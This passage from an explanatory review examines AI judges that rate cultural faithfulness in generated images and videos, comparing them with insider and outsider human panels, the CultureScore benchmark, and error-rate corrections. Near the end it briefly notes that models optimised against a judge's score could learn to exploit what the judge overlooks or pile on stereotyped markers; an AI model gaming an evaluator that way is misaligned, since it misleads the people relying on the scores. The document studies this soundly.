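However, insiders also gave higher ratings than outsiders in this study, so a judge that gave every picture a 4 would have seemed to rate like an insider. Insiders should rate exotic pictures lower than outsiders do. If Nigerians give 2 to a picture of ceremonial robes in a Lagos office and foreigners give it 4, a judge that seldom goes below 3 will be closer to the foreigners' rating, whatever it has learned about Nigeria. Lee and colleagues did not test this because they excluded pictures crowded with stereotypical symbols.

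Telling the same judge to answer first as an American and then as a Chinese person moved its ratings in the expected direction, but not far enough to replace both panels. On the Chinese pictures, the smallest average difference between any judge and the American raters was 1.26 points, compared with 0.68 for the Chinese raters. Showing the judges five pictures with human ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5, did not make them use the low scores more often. A rating gap calculated from simulated panels would therefore probably be too small. Whether the judge came from a Chinese or an American developer made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

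### Yes-or-no questions about videos

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of generous scores. Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) used them in *CultureScore* to evaluate videos of ten countries generated by three models. They took scenes that insiders had approved for *CulturalFrames* and had Google's Gemini write 9,288 questions about the people, their behaviour and the setting. Another model, Qwen3-VL, answered them based on the videos.

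One of the questions comes close to a test for exoticism. For an Indian woman leading a corporate meeting, the question was whether the office was contemporary, with neutral walls and ergonomic furniture, and free of "hyper-exoticized Indian motifs". Because this combines several conditions, an ordinary office with orange walls could get the same "no" as one full of temple carvings.

A second AI judge gave the same answers as Qwen3-VL about 82% of the time. This shows that the results don't depend entirely on one model, but two models trained on similar material could make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also consulted 45 people, five nationals living in each of nine countries. They considered 84% of the questions about settings relevant, but only 69% of those about behaviour. In Japan, the figure for behaviour was 44%.

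The residents also ranked the three models by cultural faithfulness, with Google's Veo 3.1 Fast first, Wan 2.2 second and LTX-2 last. The AI judge gave Wan 2.2 the highest score, 56.8%, followed by LTX-2 with 51.4% and Veo with 51.0%. Three models are too few to show how well the score matches residents' opinions, and the researchers tested Veo on only about a tenth of the prompts. Rani and colleagues recommend using the score alongside human evaluation. They also warn that developers who optimise for the score could produce superficial or stereotyped cultural markers, since a video can gain points for each expected detail it contains.

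### Checking a cheap judge against insiders

AI judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Lee and colleagues spent about $1,700 on 187,800 AI judgements, less than one cent each. They paid their human raters $20 an hour, so a rater who took a minute per picture would cost 33 cents per picture. A developer can also run the same AI judge on every new model, whereas a human panel may be stricter the second time.

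But an AI judge that misses ornament will miss it every time. Lee and colleagues point out that developers also use AI judges' scores to train models. An image model could therefore learn to produce whatever the judge overlooks.

None of these studies compared AI judges with outsiders on exotic pictures, so it is unclear whether the judges' ratings reflect outsiders' expectations of such pictures. A researcher could test this with pictures that only outsiders accept and pictures that only insiders accept. A judge that is merely lenient would accept both kinds, while one whose ratings reflect outsiders' expectations would accept only the first.

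Even an inaccurate judge can help estimate how common a fault is, provided that insiders first measure its mistakes on a sample. GPT-4o flagged excessive patterns on 14% of the Mridangams. It caught 18% of the decorated drums and wrongly flagged 6% of the plain ones. The true share of decorated drums is then:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.14 − 0.06) ÷ (0.18 − 0.06) ≈ 0.67

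This is almost exactly the facilitator's figure of 66%, which is expected because the error rates come from the same 50 pictures. The formula is useful when a researcher applies those rates to thousands of new pictures.

With a judge this poor, though, small changes in the share flagged have large effects on the estimate. If GPT-4o had flagged 12% of the drums instead of 14%, the estimate would have fallen from 67% to 50%. With a judge that caught 90% of the decorated drums and had the same false-alarm rate, the same drop would lower the estimate by only about two points. The error rates may also change when an image model starts making different mistakes, so insiders would have to label a fresh sample for each new model. A few hundred pictures should be enough if the judge is reasonably accurate.
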